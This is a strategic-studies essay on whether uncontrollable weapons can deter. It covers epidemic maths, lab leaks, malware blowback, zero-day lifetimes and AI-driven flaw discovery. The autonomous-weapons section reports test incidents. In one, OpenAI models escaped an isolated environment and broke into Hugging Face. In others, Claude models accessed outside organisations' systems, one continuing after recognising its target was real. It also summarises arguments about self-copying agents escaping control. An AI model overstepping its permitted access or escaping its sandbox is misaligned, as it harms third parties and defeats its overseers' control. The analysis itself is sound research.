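A contagious pathogen comes back to its user when infected travellers arrive and start an epidemic. Let *x* be the probability that the chain of infections from one traveller dies out by itself. If the traveller infects *m* people, all *m* of their chains must die out too, which has probability *x*ᵐ. Epidemiologists often assume that *m* follows a geometric distribution, in which many people infect nobody and a few infect many. If each case infects *R* others on average, averaging over *m* gives

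*x* = 1 / (1 + *R* − *Rx*)

The solutions are *x* = 1 and *x* = 1/*R*, and the second applies when *R* is above 1. With an *R* of 2, one imported case fails to start an epidemic half the time. The probability that ten imported cases all fail to start one is (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand.

This standard result assumes that chains of infection do not affect each other and that nearly everyone can catch the disease. *Will an outbreak exceed available resources for control?* (Thompson, Gilligan and Cunniffe, 2020) notes that epidemiologists used it during the West African Ebola epidemic to judge the danger to Nigeria. In the paper's simulations of a population of 1,000 with an *R* of 2, nearly every outbreak infected either at most 20 people or between 700 and 860. A government therefore could not plan on a moderate outbreak at home unless it was confident of bringing *R* down.

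Real diseases can spread more unevenly than the geometric distribution implies. *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* suggests that about 10 percent of infectious people may have caused 80 percent of further infections. Most imported cases then do not start an outbreak. The table applies a formula from *Assessing the Impact of Reduced Travel on Exportation Dynamics* to a disease that spreads this unevenly, with the same *R* of 2.

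| Imported cases | Chance of escaping an epidemic, geometric spread | Chance of escaping, very uneven spread |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 89% |
| 2 | 25% | 79% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 31% |
| 100 | Practically zero | About 0.001% |

Uneven spread helps a country that receives a few cases but makes almost no difference to one that receives a hundred. Closing the borders early could keep the number of imported cases down. But a disease released in a large trading country would soon reach other countries, and travellers could bring it from any of them.

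### Influenza in 1977 and mirror bacteria

In 1977 an influenza virus that had disappeared twenty years earlier returned and spread around the world. Investigators found it first in north-eastern China and soon afterwards in the Soviet Union. It mostly made people under about 20 ill, because older people had been exposed to the virus before. Influenza viruses change constantly as they circulate, but this one's genes were almost identical to those of strains from around 1950, so someone had evidently kept it frozen.

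The leading explanation is an accident in a laboratory or a trial of a live vaccine. Dhawan and colleagues note that many samples had a trait typical of weakened vaccine strains. An outbreak of a related virus at Fort Dix, an American army base, had revived interest in such vaccines in 1976. According to *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment*, experts at a World Health Organization meeting that April had urged extreme caution with live vaccines because the virus might spread. Chinese and Soviet virologists denied an accident, and Western scientists avoided the subject so as not to damage Cold War cooperation.

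According to *The Growing Phenomenon of ‘Frozen’ Virus Genome Sequences*, genetic differences suggest that the virus had been circulating for about a year before anyone detected it. If so, border controls imposed on detection would have come far too late. The disease was mild and its release probably accidental, so the episode is weak evidence of how many people a weapon would kill. It is better evidence that a pathogen can escape its handlers and reach every continent before they know it is out.

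Keeping pathogens at all carries a risk of accidents of this kind. Dhawan and colleagues count 70 reported laboratory leaks between 1901 and 2024, of which 56 infected people in the wider community and 29 killed someone. Leaks that harmed nobody are less likely to appear in such a list, so these shares are probably too high for leaks in general.

Mirror bacteria, which nobody has made, would be an extreme case. In December 2024 a group of scientists warned in *Science* that such organisms could be a grave danger to people, animals and plants. Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* reports that the group included two Nobel laureates and Kate Adamala, a biologist who had been working towards mirror cells. The group recommended that nobody try to create mirror bacteria unless new evidence showed that the danger was not extraordinary.

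*Microbial Primer*, a review of mirror bacteria, concludes that neither secure laboratories nor medical countermeasures could currently reduce the risk to an acceptable level, because immune systems would probably struggle to recognise the bacteria. *Researchers call for global discussion about possible risks from "mirror bacteria"* (2024), a release from the American genomics institute JCVI, put the ability to make them at least a decade away. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimates ten to 30 years.

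A state that released mirror bacteria would have no good reason to expect its own people or crops to escape harm, so the bacteria would be close to worthless as a threat between rational governments. A government that did not care about its own survival might still be tempted to use them, and an article in Think Global Health argues that scientists' self-restraint therefore has to become lasting policy.

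### Malware that came home

In June 2017 malware called NotPetya, which Western governments later blamed on Russia, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world within hours. The attackers had hidden it in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, and it reached foreign firms through their offices in Ukraine. The Danish shipping company Maersk and the American drug maker Merck each lost hundreds of millions of dollars. Tom Bossert, the White House homeland security adviser at the time of the attack, put the total damage at more than $10 billion.

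The malware also hit Russian companies. The state oil company Rosneft and the steelmaker Evraz reported infections, though both said that production continued. Outsiders do not know whether the attackers failed to foresee the infections in Russia or accepted them. If they accepted them, the episode suggests that a government will accept some harm at home when it expects most of the harm to fall elsewhere.

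Programmers can limit what malware does even if they cannot limit where it spreads. Stuxnet spread far beyond its Iranian target but did almost no harm elsewhere because it acted only on particular equipment. A weapon meant to wreck a whole economy could not be so selective. If two AI-armed states ran their factories on the same software, each would risk damaging its own factories by attacking the other's. China has for years been replacing American software in its government offices and state companies, and a state that finished doing this could attack its rival's software with less fear of damaging its own.

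### Autonomous weapons that malfunction

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, highly automated American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. Dubber and Lazar compare losing control of a single physical weapon to an industrial accident, because the damage soon stops.

Dubber and Lazar worry about military AI agents that copy themselves, because defenders would have to find every copy. They think removing all the copies could mean rebuilding large parts of the world's telecommunications, and they expect states to rush such agents into service before testing them properly.

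Dubber and Lazar answer critics who think AI agents are too fragile to operate alone by citing NotPetya, which caused enormous damage without any ability to adapt. They answer those who expect defenders to notice such large programs being copied by citing thieves who took hundreds of gigabytes from companies without being detected in time. They concede that an agent split between distant machines would run slowly. They show that an escape is conceivable, but nobody can yet say how likely it is, or how long a copy would last once governments and software companies were hunting it.

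Two disclosures in July 2026 gave some evidence for the worry about control. Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, reports that during a test, OpenAI's models escaped an isolated environment through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a check of 141,006 of the company's own test runs, which found six in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but an error had left the connection open.

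The models mostly assumed that the real companies were part of the exercise. Claude Opus 4.7 kept attacking after it recognised that its target was real. Claude Mythos 5 suspected that its target was real but then concluded otherwise, and a newer research model stopped. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached had not noticed the intrusions.

Anthropic found no sign that any model was pursuing a goal of its own or trying to copy itself elsewhere, so its incidents are not the kind of escape that Dubber and Lazar fear. The failures were rare, about one run in 23,500, but they happened in tests that were supposed to be sealed, through an ordinary mistake and a false belief about the setting. A military agent kept for retaliation would face a similar problem, because it would have to tell a real war from an exercise. If it got this wrong, it could attack a country that had done nothing.

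### Threats that leave something to chance

A threat can deter even if carrying it out would also harm the attacker. Nixon seems to have thought otherwise, and gave up biological weapons partly because nobody would carry out such a threat. But nuclear weapons would also harm the country that used them. Baum cites estimates that a war with about 1,200 American and Russian warheads would cool the planet by about 4°C, and one with 4,000 by about 8°C. Even an attacker that met no retaliation would lose much of its harvest. Mikhail Gorbachev cited nuclear winter as one reason for wanting to calm the arms race, but the nuclear powers went on deterring each other.

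In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling explained how a threat can work even if carrying it out would be suicidal. He described "the threat that leaves something to chance", in which a government starts, or allows, a process that might get out of hand, such as moving armies close together in a crisis, without having to promise that it will destroy both sides. Its enemy then has to choose between backing down and sharing the risk.

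Suppose each side would lose 1,000 units in an uncontrolled war. The attacker values a province at 10 units, and the defender values it at 30. If resisting creates a 2 percent risk of uncontrolled war, each side faces an expected loss of 20 units, which is too much for the attacker but acceptable to the defender. Any risk between 1 and 3 percent would have the same effect. If the attacker valued the province more than the defender did, no level of risk would deter the attacker and still be acceptable to the defender.

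Self-propagating weapons fit this model badly for two reasons. First, the user must be able to adjust the risk, which is impossible after a release. If the number of people each case infects follows a geometric distribution with a mean of 2, ten infected people start an epidemic 999 times in 1,000, and the user cannot stop the epidemic if the enemy gives in. Second, the risk must depend on what the enemy does. A state that keeps dangerous pathogens runs some risk of an accident every year, and its enemy cannot avoid that risk by not attacking. The same is true of an AI agent that might escape from a test.

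An automated system that retaliated if its country was cut off would come closer to Schelling's idea. Dubber and Lazar think such a "cyber dead hand" would appeal to smaller powers that cannot afford nuclear forces. It would tie the risk to an attack, provided it did not also retaliate when a cable broke by accident.

Fear of blowback is also likely to restrain retaliation more in a non-nuclear conflict than in a nuclear one, because the victim would have more left to lose. After a large nuclear attack, leaders might not care whether their retaliation spoiled the next harvest. Drones or malware would probably leave most of the victim's people alive, and leaders who released a plague in reply would endanger them. Schelling's argument implies that uncontrollable weapons still have some deterrent effect, but mainly against an enemy who doubts that the other side's leaders would stay calm.

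### Vaccinating one's own side

A state could try to restore control by vaccinating its people first. More than half the population must be immune to stop a disease with an *R* of 2 from spreading. If the vaccine prevents 80 percent of infections, the state has to vaccinate more than 62.5 percent of its people, or over 210 million in the United States. Vaccinating 75 percent would bring *R* down to 0.8, and each imported case would then lead to an average of five cases, counting itself, which an advanced state could cope with.

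A state could hardly vaccinate its population in secret. The United States took almost eight months to fully vaccinate half its people against COVID-19. An enemy could obtain a dose, work out which disease it was for and begin its own vaccinations. The enemy might also conclude that an attack was coming and strike first, even if the campaign was purely defensive. Baum argues that mass vaccination could limit the spread of a contagious weapon but would also limit its value as a deterrent.

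A state could instead stockpile the vaccine and use it only after being attacked. It would then need months to vaccinate a damaged country, and its enemy could use those months to prepare. Vaccination would not protect allies or trading partners unless they joined in, and each one that did would make the secret harder to keep. The protection also might not last. In late 2021, the Omicron variant of COVID-19 infected many vaccinated people, and a pathogen spreading through an enemy's population could evolve to do the same.

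## Whether a threat can be shown without spoiling it

To deter an enemy, a government has to deliberately reveal something about its threat, because a threat cannot influence an enemy that has never heard of it. This creates a signalling paradox when a weapon does much less harm once the enemy knows about it. A government can also reveal a weapon unintentionally, for example by vaccinating its people before launching a biological attack, which shows the enemy which disease to prepare for.

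A state can display its nuclear weapons without making them less effective. In October 1961 the Soviet Union tested a bomb of about 50 megatons, the largest that any country has exploded. The test alarmed other governments but did not help them survive such a bomb. Koblentz observes that the superpowers could flaunt their nuclear forces because doing so did not help the other side defend itself. By contrast, a government that names its pathogen tells the enemy which vaccine to make, and one that shows it can shut down a power station tells the station's engineers where to look for the weakness.

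*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017), by the political scientists Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long, takes its title from Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*. In the film, the Soviet Union has a machine that will destroy all life if anyone attacks the country, but has not yet announced it, so it fails to deter a rogue American general. Announcing the machine would not have weakened it, because it would work whether or not Americans knew about it. Green and Long worry more about "clandestine capabilities", which may stop working once an enemy learns of them.

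### What an unproven claim is worth

A state with such a weapon can stay silent, claim to have it without evidence, or prove it. The table uses invented numbers to compare a nuclear missile with hidden access to a power grid. Each figure is the probability the enemy assigns to the weapon existing, multiplied by the damage the enemy would expect after taking precautions. The figures don't account for doubt about whether the owner would use the weapon.

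| What the owner does | Nuclear missile | Hidden access to a grid |
|---|---|---|
| Stays silent | 5% × 100 = 5 | 5% × 100 = 5 |
| Makes a claim without proof | 30% × 100 = 30 | 30% × 80 = 24 |
| Proves it | 100% × 100 = 100 | 100% × 10 = 10 |

The missile's owner should prove that the missile exists, while the owner of the access does best to claim it without ever offering proof. But a state with no access could make the same claim, and a rival that has heard several bluffs will be less likely to believe the next claim. If belief fell to 10 percent, the claim would be worth 8 units, which is less than proof would be worth.

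### When governments reveal

In 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, said of American policy, "We will reveal for deterrence, and we will conceal for war-fighting advantage." In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long (2020) try to explain which capabilities governments reveal and which they conceal during a long peacetime rivalry. They argue that a state is more likely to reveal a capability that it could duplicate or that its enemy would struggle to counter. A unique capability that the enemy could easily counter should stay secret.

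Their earlier article gives an example of each kind. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed an electronic warfare programme called Canopy Wing in the early 1980s to interfere with Soviet military command. The Soviet Union could have repaired the weaknesses it targeted fairly easily, so Washington kept the programme secret. In 1983, by contrast, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and the Reagan administration revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air-defence communications showing that Moscow was lying about the incident. The interceptions were useful but not unique. New procedures and encryption would have been expensive, and the Soviet air-defence bureaucracy was likely to resist the change.

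An adversary that learns of a capability can counter it, as the Soviet Union did with American tracking of its submarines. The United States kept its success secret in the 1960s because it feared that the Soviet Union would build quieter submarines. A spy ring later told Moscow, the Soviet Union built them, and the United States needed years to recover part of its tracking ability.

The account explains these choices well, but none of the examples shows that revealing a fragile weapon prevented a war. The 1983 disclosure, for example, won an argument about an airliner. Revealing a technology may also help it spread to other countries, a risk David Allison and Stephen Herzog raised in a published exchange with Green and Long. This risk is especially serious for cheap weapons such as pathogens.

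Complete secrecy has drawbacks even in wartime, and leaders cannot plan a threat around a weapon their advisers do not know about. In *Article Review 145*, a review of the 2020 study, Holmes (2020) warns that a weapon may perform badly if its users never practise with it under realistic conditions. Green and Long add that even in classified American war games, many participants do not have access to all the relevant secret programmes. One participant called the secret weapons "magic pixie dust" because players have to trust that they will work.

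### Threats that nobody heard

Iraq came close to building the doomsday machine in Kubrick's *Dr. Strangelove*. During the 1991 Gulf War it kept a secret reserve of mobile missiles with chemical and biological warheads. Their commanders had authority to launch if a nuclear weapon hit Baghdad or if they lost contact with the leadership. Israel and the United States learned of the arrangement only in 1995, from Iraqi officials, so it could not have influenced their decisions during the war.

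Secrecy also made the arrangement dangerous. Allied aircraft bombed Iraq's command bunkers and communications without knowing that cutting off the missile commanders might lead them to launch. Iraq had good reason to publicise the launch condition, because an enemy that knew about it might have left some communications intact.

Iraq's own explanation deserves some doubt, since a government caught with forbidden weapons has a strong incentive to call them deterrents. Iraq told the United Nations in 1995 that its chemical and biological weapons were for deterrence, but Koblentz notes that UN inspectors found evidence that it had also planned to use them in surprise attacks.

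North Korea reportedly made a similar mistake in the late 1960s, when its forces repeatedly attacked American and South Korean targets. Its leaders believed that their new chemical and biological weapons would discourage a strong American response. The United States did not know about the weapons and responded forcefully, and North Korea then moderated its behaviour and reconsidered how much the weapons deterred. The evidence is thin, but the story illustrates how a state can take risks because it believes a secret threat protects it.

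A hidden weapon can do great damage without deterring anyone beforehand. On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers used by Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, exploded almost simultaneously, and its hand-held radios exploded the next day. The explosions killed about 40 people, including two children, and injured around 3,000. Israel had secretly supplied the devices with explosives inside.

Hezbollah had been firing rockets at northern Israel since October 2023. The sabotaged pagers could not deter these attacks because Hezbollah did not know about the sabotage, and if Israel had threatened to set the pagers off, Hezbollah would have thrown them away. According to news reports, Israel set them off when it did partly because it feared that Hezbollah was about to discover the sabotage. A state that expects to lose a secret weapon has a reason to use it early, which makes such weapons dangerous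 in a crisis.

### Who would admit to having a pathogen

Biberman (2021), in *The Technologies and International Politics of Genetic Warfare*, applies Green and Long's reasoning to engineered pathogens, or "genetic weapons", and concludes that whether a state reveals them depends on how badly it needs deterrence. Nuclear powers already have deterrence, so they would probably hide such weapons to keep the advantage of surprise. States and armed groups without nuclear weapons would be more likely to announce them.

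Biberman also thinks states might not need to demonstrate anything. People remember COVID-19, and the necessary skills are widespread, so it might be enough for a state to say it is willing and give some sign that it is serious. However, COVID-19 showed what a pandemic can do, but it didn't show that any particular government could start one and protect itself. If the skills are as widespread as Biberman says, almost anyone could make the threat, and bluffs would be hard to tell from real threats.

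The historical record does not fit the prediction well. The Soviet Union had nuclear weapons and hid its pathogens, as Biberman would expect. But Iraq in 1991 and North Korea in the 1960s had no nuclear weapons, needed deterrence and kept quiet anyway. Biberman could answer that older biological weapons were too unreliable to be worth announcing. But Biberman stresses in the later essay *Deterrence in the Age of Weaponizable Biotechnology* that genetic weapons would be hard to detect and trace, which gives their owners more reason to stay silent.

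The Biological Weapons Convention gives states another reason to hide an arsenal, because a member that announced one would be admitting a breach. A member can legally withdraw with three months' notice, but that would give its enemies time to prepare. Koblentz argues that the treaty makes discovery more politically damaging, and so makes secrecy more important to a state that cheats. By encouraging secrecy, the treaty also makes the weapons less useful for deterrence.

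The Convention does allow defensive research, which lets governments hint that they could make biological weapons. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed that American agencies had built a small plant able to produce biological agents, tested copies of Soviet bomblets, and worked on an engineered strain of anthrax. The agencies said the work was defensive and legal. A rival could reasonably conclude that the United States was able to make such weapons, although Washington had threatened nobody. But any country with advanced biodefence sends much the same signal, so rivals can learn little from it about that country's intentions.

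Hints can also provoke states they were not aimed at. After his capture, Saddam Hussein told an FBI interviewer that he had allowed doubts about his weapons to persist because he feared looking weak to Iran. Iran may have been more cautious as a result, but the same doubts helped the United States justify invading Iraq in 2003.

### Showing part of the threat

As a compromise, Holmes suggests showing what a force can do while hiding how it does it. A navy could demonstrate that its missiles hit ships at long range without disclosing how they find them. Green and Long think the United States managed this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s. French intelligence had obtained a KGB file showing which Western technologies Soviet spies were seeking, and the United States reportedly used it to feed them false information. Moscow learned that stealth worked, but in 1988 the CIA found no evidence that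 the Soviet Union had a system to counter it.

Mahnken points out in *Selective Disclosure*, a study from an American defence think tank, that a rival who only half understands a new weapon may spend heavily on the wrong defences. This helps the weapon's owner in a long competition, but the rival may also believe itself safer than it is, which weakens deterrence.

A state can partly disclose a stealth aircraft because a rival that knows the aircraft is hard to see on radar still has to work out how to detect it. Access to a particular power station is much harder to partly disclose. If the state with access names the station, engineers can disconnect the equipment and search it. If it says only that it can attack power stations, the rival learns little beyond what attacks on Ukraine have already shown.

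A state can also demonstrate a weapon by using it on a third party. The pager attack showed Iran that Israel could tamper with an enemy's supplies. Reuters reported that Iran's Revolutionary Guards ordered their members to stop using communication devices, but the demonstration did not prevent Iran from firing about 180 ballistic missiles at Israel two weeks after the attack. Russia's Oreshnik strike on Dnipro was partly meant to frighten NATO, but evidence that the missile did little damage may have reduced that fear.

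### The meeting in Geneva

A hacker can turn a discovered intrusion into a warning. At a secret meeting in Geneva in December 2024, Chinese officials linked years of intrusions into American ports, water utilities and airports to American support for Taiwan, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Schneier (2025), *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon*. The remarks were "indirect and somewhat ambiguous", but most of the American delegation understood them as a tacit admission and a warning.

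The Benton Institute's *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks* calls the signal the first of its kind. China had previously blamed a criminal group for the Volt Typhoon intrusions or made counter-accusations. Dakota Cary, a China specialist at the security company SentinelOne, told the *Journal* that an official would probably make such an admission only on orders from the top of the government, according to WLS-AM's *China Admits Conducting Cyberattacks Against US* (2025). The account comes from unnamed American sources, and China's foreign ministry rejected it.

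If the report is right, China's hint gave away little that was still secret, because the intrusions had been public since 2023. The hackers had worked hard to stay hidden, and nothing suggests that China wanted them to be found. The admission looks like an attempt to gain something from access that China was already losing.

SecurityWeek's *China Admitted to Volt Typhoon Cyberattacks on US Critical Infrastructure* reports that American officials thought the attacks were meant to scare the United States away from a conflict over Taiwan. An article in War on the Rocks suggests they may also be meant to slow American mobilisation once a war has begun. Washington has to know about China's access to the infrastructure to be scared by it, but slowing American forces works best if the access stays secret. China may want both, but each warning helps American utilities to prepare. Nobody can tell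 whether the warning will work unless a crisis over Taiwan tests it.

### Which threats can go on parade

Drones are the easiest of the proposed weapons to display. A show at Liuyang in China in October 2025 flew nearly 16,000 illuminated drones at once. Such a show does not prove that the drones could find targets or get past defences, but a government can demonstrate those abilities separately on a test range without revealing its depots or guidance software. The display still weakens the threat somewhat, because a rival can count the drones and buy interceptors.

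| Threat | What a state can show | What the enemy gains |
|---|---|---|
| Drone swarms | Large formations, test strikes, factories | A rough idea of how many interceptors to buy |
| Missile or drone attacks on infrastructure | The weapons and their record in other wars | Time to protect sites and store spare parts |
| Cyberattacks on infrastructure | Past attacks, skilled hackers, an intrusion already discovered | Clues for finding and removing other access |
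| Sabotage of industry | Past operations against others | A reason to inspect suppliers and equipment |
| Pathogens | Defensive research and scientific skill | Evidence of a treaty breach, and a head start on vaccines if the state names the agent |

Naming a pathogen would not always spoil the threat quickly. In 2004 Koblentz wrote that a new vaccine against a biological weapon typically took eight to ten years to develop, so an enemy might have known about the pathogen for years before it could vaccinate against it. The first COVID-19 vaccines took less than a year. The faster enemies can make vaccines, the more a government loses by naming its weapon.

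### Proof without disclosure

A zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true while revealing nothing else, could in principle let a state prove a cyber capability without giving it away. In 2023 Santiago Cuéllar, Eran Tromer and colleagues described Cheesecloth, a tool that applies such proofs to software flaws. The two sides agree on a copy of a program and on what counts as breaking it. The prover then shows that it knows an input that breaks the program, without revealing the input. The tool worked on real flaws, including Heartbleed, a serious bug in software that protects internet traffic.

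The researchers wanted to help people warn the public about flaws without helping criminals. The method would be harder to use for threats. The rival learns from the proof which program contains a flaw, so it can search that program with AI or stop using it. A flaw in a copy also does not prove that the attacker can reach a real power station or do lasting damage there. The method has no equivalent for pathogens, because no calculation can yet establish what a new disease would do to a population.

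AI may help states demonstrate cyber threats mainly by making the capabilities easier to replace. If a state needs a year to find a new way into a network and the enemy closes a revealed one in a week, revealing it leaves the state without access for most of a year. If AI finds a replacement in a week, the state can reveal one route as proof and soon have another. Green and Long's account implies that governments would then reveal more. But AI also helps defenders find flaws, so there may be fewer replacements to find, even if AI finds them faster.

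Published tests of AI models already show a general ability without revealing particular flaws. When Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, rival governments could infer what a state with a similar model might do, and that they should search their own software.

A convincing demonstration can still frighten a rival into attacking. If access to the rival's power grid is most useful in a surprise attack, proof of that access raises the rival's estimate of *q*, the chance that an attack is coming. The state making the demonstration would also have to show that it did not intend to strike first. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines the related problem of how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. One option is a public promise that would be damaging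 to its reputation to break. The paper warns that an aggressive government could make the same promise and break it once it had an overwhelming advantage, because its gains might far exceed that damage.

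## Whether defences would wear the threat down

A threat also has to outlast the enemy's efforts to defeat it. In the 1960s American planners calculated what it would cost to keep their missiles effective against Soviet defences, and found that they could afford it. Non-nuclear threats are harder to plan for because they lose their effect at very different speeds. A programmer may fix a software vulnerability in an afternoon, while a country could need decades to improve the air in its buildings.

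### How long a secret flaw lasts

Hackers often break in through a zero-day, a software flaw that has no published fix. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND study, examined more than 200 programs that exploit such flaws, which a private research group had gathered between 2002 and 2016. The flaws stayed secret for 6.9 years on average. A quarter stayed secret for less than about a year and a half, and another quarter for more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, other people found and published about 5.7 percent of the group's stock. Nothing about a flaw reliably predicted how long it would stay secret.

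A state could therefore have counted on a single flaw for years, but an attack that relied on several was less dependable. If flaws disappear at a steady rate, an average life of 6.9 years means that about 13 percent vanish each year. An attack that needed four flaws at once, as Stuxnet did, would have a 56 percent chance of still working a year later.

Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that the study's sample was small and possibly unusual. The study also measured how often flaws became public, not how often a rival intelligence agency found them and kept quiet. Flaws the group had bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* quotes an industry estimate of about one year for flaws in general.

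Fixing a flaw does not always remove a hacker who is already inside a network, because the hacker may have stolen passwords or opened other ways in. The victim has to search for those separately.

### Finding flaws faster than fixing them

AI has made finding software flaws much faster. In May 2026 Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and about 50 partners had used Claude Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious flaws in a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as an older model had helped it find in an earlier version.

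Repairs lagged far behind reports of flaws. A serious flaw took two weeks on average to fix, and maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported in open-source software. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down.

That was an early count, and the gap has since grown. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critical review by a security company, reports that Anthropic's public ledger listed 37,966 findings in November and only 217 fixes. The ledger probably understates the fixes, because VulnCheck counted 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, but even that is only about 1% of the findings.

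The number of findings marked as duplicates rose from two in September to 1,670 in November. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that other people find the same flaws while the reports are pending. Some of the increase may be because Anthropic updates the ledger in large batches.

Different AI models still miss much of what the others find. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, had seven models search core parts of Windows without its source code. At a cost of about $53,500, the models found 146 unknown flaws that were still present in a version released nine months later. In 77 of 110 cases in which a model found such a flaw, another model had already looked at the same piece of code and never reported a flaw there. A rival with a similar model could therefore miss a flaw that a state is keeping secret. But with so much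 more searching, secret flaws may be found sooner than they used to be, and RAND's estimate of 5.7 percent a year may now be too low.

However, flaws are not running out. GPT-6 Sol found 43 new ones in the last third of its allotted work, nearly twice as many as in the middle third. OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026) reports that AI coding tools are increasing "security debt", the backlog of weaknesses that developers have yet to fix.

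Public records show the same imbalance. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, found that the number of published flaws more than doubled in 2026, and that serious flaws over a decade old turned up several times more often than before. But neither the time from report to fix nor the time from publication to attack has noticeably changed. Users then have to install the fix. In one older study cited in *SoK*, an update to company software could take more than six months to reach 90 percent of machines.

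Very few people do much of the work. In October 2026 many websites went down during a security scare over PHP, a programming language behind nearly 70 percent of sites. Quintin (2026), in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source*, notes that a small number of volunteers maintain PHP in their free time.

### Weapons that spoil get used sooner

*Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) models when a state should use a flaw that it might lose. An unused flaw survives each period, such as a year, with probability *P*, and a used flaw survives with the lower probability *S*. *V* is the flaw's value to its owner, *w* is the weight the owner gives to the next period compared with this one, and *s* is what is at stake now.

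Using the flaw now is worth *s* plus a chance to use it again, or *s* + *wSV*. Waiting is worth *wPV*. The owner should therefore use it when the stakes exceed

*T* = *w*(*P* − *S*)*V*

The value *V* itself depends on *T*. Suppose that the stakes each year are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The owner always has the value of waiting, and also gains whatever amount the stakes exceed *T* by. That gain averages (1 − *T*)²/2 a year, so

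*V* = *wPV* + (1 − *T*)²/2

Solving the two equations together, with *w* at 0.9 and *S* at 0.1, gives these results:

| Chance of surviving a year unused (*P*) | Stakes needed for use (*T*) | Chance of use in a given year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.49 | 51% |
| 0.7 | 0.33 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 79% |

RAND's data imply a *P* of about 0.9. If AI lowered it to 0.5, a state that would have saved the flaw for a major crisis would use it in a much smaller dispute. That would weaken deterrence, which relies on holding a threat in reserve. Axelrod and Iliev predicted the same effect from the growing trade in zero-days, since more searching shortens the life of every secret flaw. They think this short life helps explain why Stuxnet's makers attacked when they did, because the worm needed four secret flaws and could not wait long.

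The model includes one owner of a flaw and no rival. Its stakes arise at random, whereas successful deterrence affects which disputes break out. A government might also leave a perishable flaw unused for fear of retaliation, so the model is better at showing the direction of the incentive than at predicting an attack.

Axelrod and Iliev also describe a case outside computing. In 2010 China stopped exporting rare earths, metals that electronics makers need, after Japan detained a Chinese trawler captain. Japan released the captain within three days, but then Japan, the United States and others invested in supplies elsewhere. Axelrod and Iliev concluded that China had used up its power to coerce in this way. They were too optimistic about the defenders. When China restricted exports again in 2025, some foreign carmakers soon had to halt production lines, despite fifteen years of warning.

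### Medicine, masks and clean air

The anthrax letters of 2001 were a small test of medical defences. Furmanski writes that exposed staff at the Senate office building took antibiotics at once and none fell ill. At two postal centres, nobody recognised the danger at first, and seven workers developed anthrax in the lungs. Two died, compared with the six expected from a 90 percent death rate. Once all the exposed workers were taking antibiotics, no further cases appeared, although the Sverdlovsk leak had suggested that people would keep falling ill for 60 to 90 days.

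The result is encouraging, but the attack was small and ordinary antibiotics work against anthrax. Health officials advised about 10,000 people to take antibiotics for 60 days, and fewer than half did. Since none of them fell ill, many had probably not inhaled a dangerous dose. Getting drugs to millions of people within days would be much harder.

A government also has to notice an attack quickly. Parthemore and Weber (2021), in *A Deterrence by Denial Strategy for Addressing Biological Weapons*, argue that genetic sequencing, sewage monitoring, and faster tests and vaccines could make a mass attack futile, and so discourage anyone from trying. Early detection has a weaker record than this suggests. The United States has run BioWatch, a network of air samplers in major cities, since 2003, but in 2015 Congress's audit office concluded that the government lacked reliable information on whether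 the network could detect an attack.

In 2021 the G7 governments backed a goal of having a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new pathogen. Britain approved the first fully tested COVID-19 vaccine 326 days after scientists published the virus's genome. If each round of infection takes five days, 100 days allow 20 rounds. With an *R* of 2, one case leads to about a million new cases in the 20th round. With an *R* of 1.2, it leads to about 38. A fast vaccine is therefore most useful to a country that has already slowed the disease by other means.

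Cleaner air and protective equipment could reduce the threat, though they have worked better in laboratories than in daily life. In a 2022 experiment, ultraviolet lamps thought safe for people removed about 98 percent of airborne bacteria in a room-sized chamber. A trial of ultraviolet units in four Australian care homes, published in 2025, found about a tenth fewer respiratory infections, a difference that could be due to chance. A large trial in Bangladesh raised mask-wearing in villages from 13 to 42 percent and reduced symptomatic infections by about 9 percent.

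These trials tested partial use against ordinary diseases. People who feared for their lives might wear better masks more carefully, if they could get them. In March 2020 the American stockpile held about 12 million N95 respirators, close-fitting masks that filter out at least 95 percent of test particles. Officials thought a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion.

Clean air and good masks work against almost any airborne pathogen, so a state that invested heavily in them could weaken a biological threat without knowing which pathogen its enemy has.

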